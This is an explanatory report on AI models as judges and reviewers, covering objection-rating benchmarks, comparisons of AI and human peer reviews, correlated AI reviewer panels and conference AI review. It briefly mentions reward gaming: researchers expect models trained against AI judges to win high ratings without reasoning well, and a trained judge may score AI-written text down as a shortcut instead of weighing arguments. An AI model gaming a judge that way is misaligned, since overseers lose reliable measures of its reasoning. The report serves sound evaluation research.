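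Both objections start with almost the same words and deny that the argument bridges the gap between "is" and "ought", so anyone who checks only whether an objection reaches the right verdict will rate them equally. Someone who relayed the objection to premise 1 would be telling the writer model to fix a premise that has nothing wrong with it. One way to catch this mistake is to ask whether someone who rejects the conclusion could still accept the premise under attack.

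### Measuring how well a judge sorts objections

The 2025 paper scores AI judges mainly by their *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which compares how the judge and the expert order each pair of objections to the same position. A correct order adds nothing to the error, a reversed order adds the gap between the expert's two ratings, and a tie adds half that gap. The paper averages the error over each position's pairs, then over all positions.

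Suppose an expert gives overall ratings to three objections to the bus report: 0.9 for the missing battery costs, 0.6 for the misleading electricity price, and 0 for the complaint that the introduction is too short. An AI judge gives them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6.

| Pair | Gap between expert ratings | Judge's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery costs and electricity price | 0.3 | Reversed | 0.30 |
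| Battery costs and introduction | 0.9 | Tied | 0.45 |
| Electricity price and introduction | 0.6 | Correct | 0 |

The ranking error is (0.30 + 0.45 + 0) / 3 = 0.25. Guessing would add half of each gap on average, for an error of 0.30, so this judge is barely better than chance. Most of its error comes from rating a serious objection and a worthless one as equally good, which is the mistake that matters most in a relay. Confusing two objections that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 would have added very little to the error.

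On the 2025 version of the dataset, random ratings had an error of 0.173. The table shows how some models did, along with two newer results from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026:

| Judge | Test | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 2025 | 0.173 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.080 |
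| Qwen 3.6-27B | 2026 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 0.050 |

GPT-5's error was a little less than half that of random guessing. The margins of error in the 2025 test were about 0.02, too wide to separate GPT-5 from Opus 4.1. The 2026 figures come from a small separate test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 ones, but Opus 4.8 was probably a much better judge than any 2025 model in the table.

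Turning on a model's extended reasoning mode made little difference in 2025. Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. All of these models wrote out some reasoning before rating, even with the mode off. In 2026, Opus 4.8's error was 0.065 instead of 0.050 when it gave a number without extended thinking. Some reasoning probably helps a judge, but the case for using a lot of it is weaker. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train extended reasoning mostly on maths and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

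### The LMCA score and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

The public leaderboard uses a different measure. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. A model that reproduced the experts' ratings exactly would score 100. But experts' ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the objection, such as how carefully they read it that day, which no judge can predict. Based on how well the experts agreed with each other, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85.

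Neither the ranking error nor the correlation shows whether a judge is consistently too generous. If a judge rates every objection 0.3 higher than the experts do, its ranking error is zero and its correlation is perfect. A good LMCA score therefore suggests that a model can put objections in a sensible order, but not that an objection it rates 0.8 is serious. A relay should use such ratings to decide which objections to read first, not as a pass mark.

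The LMCA score is one part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which makes up the headline figure on the same leaderboard. The index also includes two tests that don't involve judging objections:

- ACCoRD (20% of the index) checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is.
- DTBench (20%) has multiple-choice questions about decision theory, especially situations in which someone can predict the model's choice or the model interacts with copies of itself.

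LMCA makes up the other 60% of the index. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at about 91, which is what an ideal judge would get by scoring 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests, which count for 20% each. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, collaborated on the index, though the main raters work at Redwood.

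Opus 5's index score of 73.6 combines its LMCA score with its scores on two other tests, so it isn't a measure of how well the model judges arguments. If Opus 5 had perfect scores on the other two tests, its LMCA score would be (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56, so its real LMCA score must be at least that high. The researchers describe the best LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling of 85, and they loosely expect models to start approaching it around August 2027. Index scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, so newer models may already have passed Opus 5.

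Even a model that scored at the ceiling would have shown only that it can rate objections someone else has written. Finding the questionable premise in a ten-page transport report is a different task. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* tested judges on full reports, but many LMCA positions are a single paragraph, and a rater typically needs 5 to 15 minutes for a short position and objection. Some positions are much longer. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version of the dataset, gives the range as one line to many-page essays.

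The researchers can also test how well models write objections. One model writes a new objection to a position that already has rated objections, and another model rates it, using the existing ratings as examples. The researchers consider these new ratings fairly accurate, but the index doesn't include them yet.

### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether a fairly small amount of expert data could improve an AI judge. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, a downloadable model, which was asked to score each objection with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or digit, and the final rating was the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. If the model gave 6 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the rating would be 7.

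Training then shifted the probabilities towards the expert's rating. Digits close to the expert's also got some credit, since an expert who says 0.7 might easily have said 0.6. The researchers repeated this with five different splits of the data, each time testing the judge on objections it hadn't seen, and the judge improved every time. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

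Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. In one of the five tests, Cooper had rated 100 objections 0.1 or lower. The table shows how the model rated these worthless objections:

| Written by | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

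The trained judge must have become better at telling objections apart, because its ranking error improved. A judge could also get to 0% by giving everything a low rating, but that wouldn't improve its ranking error.

The untrained model's figures are a bad sign for anyone who hopes to sort critiques automatically. Suppose that 85 out of 100 AI-written objections are worthless, roughly the share that GiveWell found useless. A judge that gives top ratings to 29% of the worthless ones would rate about 25 of them highly. Even if it also gave top ratings to all 15 good objections, most of the top-rated objections would be worthless.

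### Did the judge prefer AI-written objections?

Part of the gap between 29% and 10% may come from how the researchers built LMCA, rather than from a bias in the model towards AI-written text, which other experiments have tested more directly. The researchers had language models write many objections and asked their best AI judges to rate them. They then picked objections on which the judges disagreed, and some that the judges rated highly, whether or not the ratings were deserved. The bad AI-written objections in LMCA therefore include many that at least one AI judge had already overrated, while the bad objections written by people weren't selected this way.

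Suppose language models write 1,000 worthless objections, and AI judges overrate 100 of them. If the researchers keep those 100 and 200 of the others, the judges will overrate a third of the worthless objections in the dataset, although they overrated only a tenth of the original 1,000. The gap would appear even if the judges had no preference for AI-written text.

The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, because nobody selected the objections to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular. But different models often make the same mistakes, so an objection that fooled one judge is more likely to fool another. The untrained model gave even worthless objections written by people an average score of 0.62, so its main problem was overrating bad objections in general.

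The trained judge may have learned a shortcut too. AI-written objections in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Raters didn't see who wrote an objection, but they could often tell. A judge could therefore improve its score by recognising AI writing and marking it down, without understanding the arguments any better. Such a judge would be useless to a relay whose objections all come from a critic model.

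The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model when the researchers reworded the objections, so it hadn't simply memorised particular phrases. Rewording hardly changed its ratings, though this was also true before training. The judge may still have relied on qualities such as vagueness or confidence, which usually remain after rewording.

Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the trained judge doing worse than the original model in two of the five tests. The researchers then trained one judge for longer, on 262 objections. Its ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin. This suggests that the judge learned something about the arguments themselves, because few habits of English style would survive translation, but the result comes from only one split of the data.

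The researchers hope eventually to use such judges to train models that reason better about conceptual questions, but they expect those models to find ways to get high ratings without reasoning well. A milder version of this problem can arise in an ordinary review. If a critic model lists 30 objections and keeps the 15 it rates highest, any bad objections left are ones it has already rated highly, so having it rate them again is unlikely to expose them.

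## AI reviewers compared with human peer reviewers, singly and in panels

An AI reviewer that misses a third of the flaws in a report might still miss fewer than a human expert would. Peer review, in which researchers criticise each other's papers, lets us compare the two, because experts have already written detailed criticism of many thousands of papers and a model can review the same ones.

### The strongest result for AI reviewers

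The comparison most favourable to AI reviewers is King and Worthington (2026), *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. It used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on academics' work before it goes to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews, with ten papers getting two each. These reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

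Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice. For the "matched" reviews, it had only the paper and the human experts' guidelines. For the "tuned" reviews, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per paper. GPT-5.5 then compared human and AI reviews of the same paper. It read each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

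GPT-5.5 compared Claude's reviews with human experts' reviews without seeing the papers, and it never preferred a human review. When Claude had the same instructions as the experts, GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time, according to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026). EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports 132 wins for Claude's tuned reviews, which leaves two of the 134 pairs undecided. When GPT-5.5 could also read the paper, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026).

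Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 pairs (87%).

According to the Chinese news report *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (新智元, 2026), GPT-5.5 gave the AI reviews an average score of 8.7 out of 10 and the human reviews 6.0. The gaps were widest for suggesting relevant literature (9.55 against 4.73) and commenting on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95). Web access explains much of the advantage on literature, because Claude won all of those comparisons with web access but only 62% without it.

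The low human score for figures suggests that GPT-5.5 rewarded reviewers for covering more parts of a paper, since many experts hadn't mentioned the figures. An expert who thinks the figures are fine and spends two pages on a mistake in the method may be more useful than a reviewer who comments on everything, but will probably get a lower score.

The same article emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other (80%). This is mostly because GPT-5.5 nearly always chose the AI review, so an editor agreed with it by choosing the AI review too, which happened 26 times in 30. Two editors who each independently chose the AI review 87% of the time would agree on 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 = 77% of pairs. The 80% also suggests that the editors judged the same ten pairs of reviews, in which case the human evidence covers only those ten.

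### Did the AI judge just like AI prose?

The AI judge picked the AI review in every comparison, so King and Worthington ran several checks for bias. They had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. Length didn't explain the result either, since Claude's review won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were about equally long.

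The researchers also had Claude and GPT swap roles as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons. The AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging. Claude might have seen published versions of some papers during training, but without web access it scored 8.2 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026, so any such exposure probably made little difference.

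These checks make it unlikely that the AI judge simply favors AI wording, but it could still favor the points AI reviewers tend to make. If it gives higher scores for broad coverage and AI reviews cover more, rewriting a narrower human review in AI prose won't remove their advantage.

The editors' choices are better evidence on this, but the editors read only the reviews, not the papers, so they couldn't easily tell whether a review had found a paper's most serious problem. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, repeats the complaint that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. A long list of plausible objections could look better to a non-specialist than one decisive objection.

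Erz, who uses language models to review drafts and thinks they are excellent at it, repeats two other criticisms. The first is that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington say that their papers include purely qualitative studies, but that doesn't show how many. The second is that a language model drew up the criteria for comparing reviews, and nobody checked them against criteria chosen by people. The missing check matters less for the overall verdicts, on which the editors mostly agreed with GPT-5.5.

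### Fewer wrong claims

King and Worthington also checked how accurately the matched AI reviews and the human reviews described the papers. A model split each review into separate claims and compared them with the paper, without being told who had written them. It found 152 errors in 956 checks of human claims (15.9%) and 57 in 1,039 checks of Claude's claims (5.5%). At least one error appeared in 64% of the human reviews and 37% of the AI reviews.

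The checking model seems to have been accurate. When the researchers inserted 258 sentences that each reversed the meaning of a true claim, it caught all of them. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which had wrongly counted against Claude.

A claim counted as wrong only if the paper directly contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained about missing robustness tests that were in section 5. The error rates therefore measure how often reviewers misread a paper, and are weak evidence of whether the criticism was sensible. In the bus report, a critic who objected that charger costs were ignored would be wrong if page 6 listed them, but a critic who called a ten-year time horizon too short could hardly be counted as wrong.

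Misreadings are still worth avoiding, since they were one reason GiveWell's researchers rejected so many critiques. Invented evidence, GiveWell's other problem, had almost disappeared from the tuned reviews. All 651 works they cited with a standard identifier existed. In a spot check of how Claude used its sources, 99 of the 100 citations that could be assessed were relevant to the point being made. The prompt had told Claude to find each source online and include a link, which a relay can also do.

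King and Worthington say they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, which is the main gap in the study. An author who works through thirty reasonable suggestions may end up with a longer paper and the same flawed method. The experiment also didn't test how well AI reviews help editors decide what to publish.

Measuring whether reviews lead to revisions is possible, though the results can be discouraging even for human reviewers. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate economics and social-science papers in public, tracked the outcomes of 57 of its evaluations. Sixteen papers received formal responses from their authors, and at least five papers showed clear evidence of substantial revision in response to the evaluations. A comparison of AI and human reviewers on this outcome would need many papers to detect a difference.

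### Agreement with The Unjournal's experts

Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) made a different comparison using the Unjournal's evaluations in *Just Ask the Model*. They gave GPT-5 Pro about 60 papers and the rubric that the human evaluators had used. From a single prompt, the model rated each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria and wrote a critique. The main results cover 45 papers.

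For overall quality, the rank correlation between two human experts was 0.43. The correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average was 0.52, which looks better than human agreement. But an average is easier to match than one person's rating, because some of the experts' individual quirks cancel out. If k experts rate each paper and the correlation between two experts is ρ, the comparable figure for a single expert is:

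r(single) = r(average) × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With 1.9 experts per paper, the adjustment reduces GPT-5 Pro's figure from 0.52 to about 0.44, almost exactly the human figure. The margins of error are wide, at 0.26 to 0.70 for GPT-5 Pro before the adjustment and 0.13 to 0.66 for the experts, so the model could be somewhat better or much worse than another expert.

The choice of correlation also makes a big difference. A rank correlation uses only the order of the papers, while the more common Pearson correlation uses the ratings themselves. The Pearson correlation was 0.57 between two experts but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. Klotzbücher and colleagues base their favourable conclusion on the rank correlation.

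Part of the difference may arise because the model gives fewer extreme ratings. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were 6 points higher than the experts' on average, and they were closer to the middle when experts rated a paper very high or very low. Suppose experts give the bus report 30 and a better report 80, and a model gives them 65 and 80. The model ranks the two correctly, but someone who has only the bus report would see an acceptable rating for a bad report.

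Agreement also varied by criterion. On "claims and evidence", the criterion closest to what a critic model is needed for in a relay, GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with the experts' average, compared with 0.40 between two experts. On open science, meaning how well authors share their data and methods, GPT-5 Pro rated papers 17 points lower than the experts did, but the experts didn't agree with each other at all.

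GPT-5 Pro's written critiques were uneven. On some papers, it raised nearly all of the concerns that the experts shared, but on others it missed important ones or raised issues that no expert had mentioned. The researchers used GPT-5.2 Pro to judge which concerns matched, and were still checking its results by hand. Someone relaying a critique can't know in advance which kind of paper they have, so decent average coverage is only limited reassurance.

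### Mixed results from journals

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, both in medicine, with opposing results. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews were AI-written. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

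*Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports a small pilot at *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, in which AI reviews were rated higher than human ones. Five models reviewed five submissions that also had two human reviews each, and an editor rated every review on a standard questionnaire. For identifying strengths and weaknesses, the AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the human reviews 2.70. These results are preliminary, based on one editor and five of a planned 200 papers, and are interesting mainly because the models were old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

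Kim and colleagues made the most careful comparison of individual criticisms. Their 45 specialists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The specialists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the best-rated human. All three models beat the lowest-rated human on every measure.

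The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but more of their correct ones were important and well supported. One AI reviewer pointed out that a paper's method depended on a calculation that can fail when its inputs are too similar. It quoted the line of submitted code that performed the calculation without a safeguard and showed that the code crashed on such inputs, which is checking that human reviewers seldom have time to do.

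The format of the reviews favoured the models, though. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, and these reviews averaged 4.2. Human reviews averaged 8.8, because the human reviewers weren't told to keep only their best points. If the scores are roughly the share of useful criticisms, GPT-5.2 provided about 0.60 × 4.2 = 2.5 useful criticisms per paper, while a human review of average length with the higher human score would provide 0.482 × 8.8 = 4.2. When whole reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's Carnegie Mellon University page.

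The five-point limit may be an advantage for a relay, because five objections with evidence are much quicker to check than thirty, even if a few good ones get lost.

### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | AI reviewers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Which review is better | AI won nearly every pair |
| Klotzbücher and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro | Match with experts' ratings and concerns | Similar to another expert on rank order, uneven on concerns |
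| *BMJ Open* articles | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of points | Humans ahead |
| Cardiology manuscripts | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Editors' ratings on seven criteria | AI ahead on five |
| Alahdab and colleagues | Five older models | One editor's ratings | AI ahead on several questions |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Specialists' ratings of each criticism | GPT-5.2 ahead of the best human, the others level |

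Differences between models probably explain some of the conflict. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four current models and found that their detection rates for planted flaws ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. But better models can't be the whole explanation, because the old models in the *BMJ* pilot also outscored human reviewers.

The prompt seems to matter less in these studies than in the tests with planted flaws. Claude beat the Harvard experts when given only the experts' own guidelines, which left little for the special prompt and web search to improve except the suggested literature.

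Differences in field don't explain why two comparisons in medicine reached opposite results. They may explain part of the gap between the results of King and Worthington, whose papers came mostly from quantitative research, and those of Kim and colleagues, whose specialists worked in the physical, biological and health sciences. Most of the incorrect AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study came from three weaknesses: not knowing what is normal practice in a subfield, losing track of details across long papers and their supplements, and exaggerating minor issues. A specialist notices when a critic demands a test that nobody in the field needs, but a former editor from another field may miss it.

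Differences in what the studies measured are the best single explanation for their differing results. AI did well when someone judged how good a review looked overall, but less consistently when researchers counted the variety of its points or compared them with points experts had raised. These results are compatible because a review can be clear, constructive and thorough yet miss the one objection that a specialist would make. The error rates differ for a similar reason, since King and Worthington counted contradictions with the paper, whereas Kim and colleagues asked specialists whether the criticism was right.

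Nobody has varied the model, prompt, field and measure separately on the same papers, so this ranking of explanations is a judgement. A direct test would be to show King and Worthington's pairs of reviews to specialists who had read the papers and ask which reviewer had found the most serious problem.

### Eight models on one panel

Journals and conferences usually rely on several reviewers, who are supposed to notice different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, about the same as the 25.8% that another human raised. But AI reviewers overlapped with each other far more than people did, at 21.0% against 3.1%. The researchers calculated this overlap differently, so the 3.1% doesn't contradict the 25.8%. An AI reviewer can therefore replace one human reviewer about as well as another person could, but a panel of AI reviewers is a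 poor substitute for a human panel.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, December 2026), the largest test of such panels, compared up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with the human reviewers' scores as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did best.

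The eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. By the formula for correlated reviewers, an error correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 is enough to make eight equally accurate reviewers equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0. This calculation treats human errors as independent for simplicity. The effective size of Kohli's panel of nine AI judges fell by about as much on a very different task.

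That is disappointing for eight reviewers but not bad for a cheap panel. ICLR papers have averaged about 3.5 human reviews, so eight models come fairly close to the scoring of a typical human panel. Even two extra opinions may help a relay who has no experts available.

The written reviews had the same problem. Even after the researchers pooled all eight, the models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This sounds worse than it is, because human reviewers miss most of each other's points too. Suppose each additional human reviewer raises 25.8% of another reviewer's points, as in Kim and colleagues' study, and that they do so independently. Three would cover about 59% of those points, four about 70% and eight about 91%:

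share covered by n reviewers = 1 − (1 − 0.258)^n

The eight models covered 53–67%, roughly what this formula gives for three people. The calculation combines two studies of different fields and assumes that reviewers are independent, which isn't fully true because some flaws are obvious to everyone. Still, it suggests that the models' weakness is that each one adds little to the others.

### When the models read each other's reviews

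At many conferences, reviewers can change their minds after reading the authors' reply and discussing the paper. An experienced researcher called an area chair then recommends whether to accept it. The study put the models through the same stages, where human reviewers might be expected to correct each other.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that the models' ratings moved closer together but didn't become more consistent with the human ones. Suppose, for example, that human reviewers give a paper 5 on average, while four models give it 6, 7, 7 and 8. After a discussion, all four models settle on 7. The panel now looks more certain to someone who sees only the final scores, but its average is still 2 points above the human average.

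The researchers also had nine AI models act as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended a paper that the conference had rejected, but most agreed with the rejection after reading the human reviews.

This comparison is biased towards the human reviews. The real area chairs read those reviews before deciding, so an AI area chair that reads them should reach the same decision more often than one that reads AI reviews, even if the AI reviews are just as good. The 5.8% is more useful as a baseline, because unanimous AI area chairs sometimes contradict the conference even when they have read the same reviews.

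None of six attempted remedies both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scoring. They included using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. They probably failed because the models make the same errors before any discussion starts. Telling a model to stand by its own view preserves that view, which tends to contain the same error as the others. Choosing more diverse models could help only to a limited extent, since the panel already drew on different model families. Giving every model the same list of missed weaknesses may improve their coverage, but it could also make their judgements more alike.

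Separate reviews are still better for a relay than a discussion. If three critic models each read only the report, the relay can compare their overlapping lists and see which objections only one model raised. If each model reads the previous critique first, an objection that appears three times may have come from only one of them.

### Human reviews are a yardstick, not the truth

Mueller's main measure of omissions counts a weakness as missed if people raised it and the models didn't. The models get no credit for weaknesses that only they raised. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the issues that AI reviewers raised had no counterpart in any human review. If many of those are real flaws, a measure based on human reviews makes AI panels look worse than they are.

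Human reviewers also raise points that aren't flaws. King and Worthington found that 15.9% of the claims in expert reviews contradicted the paper under review, and a model loses marks for not repeating such a mistake. The recorded decisions are no more reliable, because a separate committee of the same conference might have reversed many of them.

The models' shared errors still matter. Part of the correlation between their errors could come from the human scores, since one unusually harsh score would make every model look too generous at once. But the researchers also measured human reviewers' errors against human scores and found them much less correlated than the models' errors. Flawed human scores alone wouldn't easily produce that difference.

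Human reviewers can miss flaws, so someone has to check the paper to find out whether an objection that only the AI raised is correct. Kim and colleagues had specialists do this, which makes their results more informative than a comparison of the AI's objections with the human reviewers', but few researchers can get that much expert time.

### Reviews of the same paper are growing more alike

Independent human reviews may be getting harder to find. An older study from 1990 found that two reviewers of a paper usually shared no criticisms at all. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how far this is still true by having GPT-6 Luna list the problems raised in hundreds of thousands of reviews and match those that concerned the same fault. For each pair of reviews of a paper:

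overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the review that raises fewer

If one review of the bus report raises six problems, another raises eight, and two problems appear in both, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%.

Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews appeared in late 2026. It also rose in the latest reviews at NeurIPS, at ICML (another machine-learning conference), and at two groups of journals, F1000 and PLOS. When three other models were used to extract and match problems on a sample, overlap at ICLR still rose by 7.9 to 9.6 percentage points, so the rise doesn't depend on which problems one particular model classes as the same.

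The average ICLR review raised slightly more problems than a year earlier (7.3, up from 7.2), so the reviewers hadn't become less thorough. But a third review added only 5.46 new problems to those in the other two, down from 6.12. Three-quarters of the problems in the third review were still new. Human panels remain much more varied than the AI panels in these experiments, but that advantage shrank noticeably in a single year.

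Reviewers' use of AI is the most obvious possible cause. Gusev ran the reviews through MELD, a program that detects text written or edited by language models. Two flagged reviews of the same ICLR paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Similar wording explains only a little of this difference. When a model rewrote older human reviews from an outline of their points, their overlap rose by 0.9 points.

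Another possibility is that the detector flags people who tend to make common criticisms. Gusev tested this on reviews from before ChatGPT by treating the 45% with the highest detector scores as flagged. Flagged pairs overlapped no more than the others, and in 2020 they overlapped 3.3 points less. High detector scores alone therefore don't produce the pattern.

AI use that the detector can identify doesn't account for the whole increase, because overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have asked a model for ideas and then written the review in their own words, which no detector would flag. The figures come from reviews still under discussion, so the overlap could change before the reviews are final.

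The content of AI reviews gives some reason to expect this trend. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, both on the same paper and across different papers. The agreement across papers suggests that they raise some stock objections regardless of what they read. A relay can test for this by giving the critic model an unrelated report and checking which objections recur.

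A colleague who asks a language model what is wrong with the bus report before commenting on it is also less useful as an independent check, because an objection they share with the critic model may have come from a model both times. The official would do better to ask for the colleague's own objections before sharing the AI critique, and to ask whether the colleague used a model.

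## AI review built into conferences and products

Conferences and software companies now use AI critics on thousands of texts at a time. The conferences ICLR and ICML tested AI assistance in randomised trials, which can show what the assistance changed. Evidence from AAAI comes mostly from a voluntary survey, and Microsoft has published tests of its own product.

### An AI review for every paper

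AAAI-26, a large AI conference that reviewed its papers in late 2025, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. The AI review appeared alongside at least two human reviews and contained no score or recommendation (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

The reviewer was GPT-5. It received each paper as a PDF and as converted text, because it misread some equations and tables in the PDF alone. It then examined the paper in five stages:

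1. *Story*: whether the evidence supports the paper's main claim.
2. *Presentation*: whether a researcher could follow it.
3. *Evaluations*: whether the data, comparisons and statistics are adequate. The model could run code to check.
4. *Correctness*: whether the equations, proofs and tables are right, again with code.
5. *Significance*: how the work compares with published research, which the model could search for online.

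GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The researchers checked the 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. Invented sources, like the focus groups GiveWell's critic model cited, were apparently not a problem.

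Authors and committee members could rate individual reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They sent 5,834 responses, which favoured the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. These are the differences in average ratings that the paper gives:

| Criterion | Better reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | AI | 0.61 |
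| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

These averages partly reflect who answered. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, and they gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors may also resent human reviewers because they can recommend rejection, which the AI review couldn't do. Resentment can't fully explain the authors' preference, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

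Committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would struggle to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved the conference's decisions.

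The researchers also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared it with a single request to review the paper:

| Where the error was | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
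| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system made at least eight requests per paper, so the test can't separate the benefit of the five stages from the benefit of making more requests. The test also didn't measure false alarms. When two people checked 35 of the planted errors, they agreed that only 22 were worth raising in a review, so some of the errors counted as missed may have been reasonable to leave out.

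The significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45% because the system left some out when it combined its notes. Someone who asks a critic model for a polished review could lose good objections in the same way, and may do better to ask for the full list first.

### Feedback on human reviews at ICLR

At ICLR 2025, an AI system criticised the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received its suggestions privately about an hour after submitting a selected review, and could ignore them.

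Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system classified most of the others as not needing any. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the system because it leaves out selected reviews that were already good. If reviewers revised none of the reviews without feedback, the revision rate for all selected reviews was 22.4% (5,031 of 22,467), more than double the control rate.

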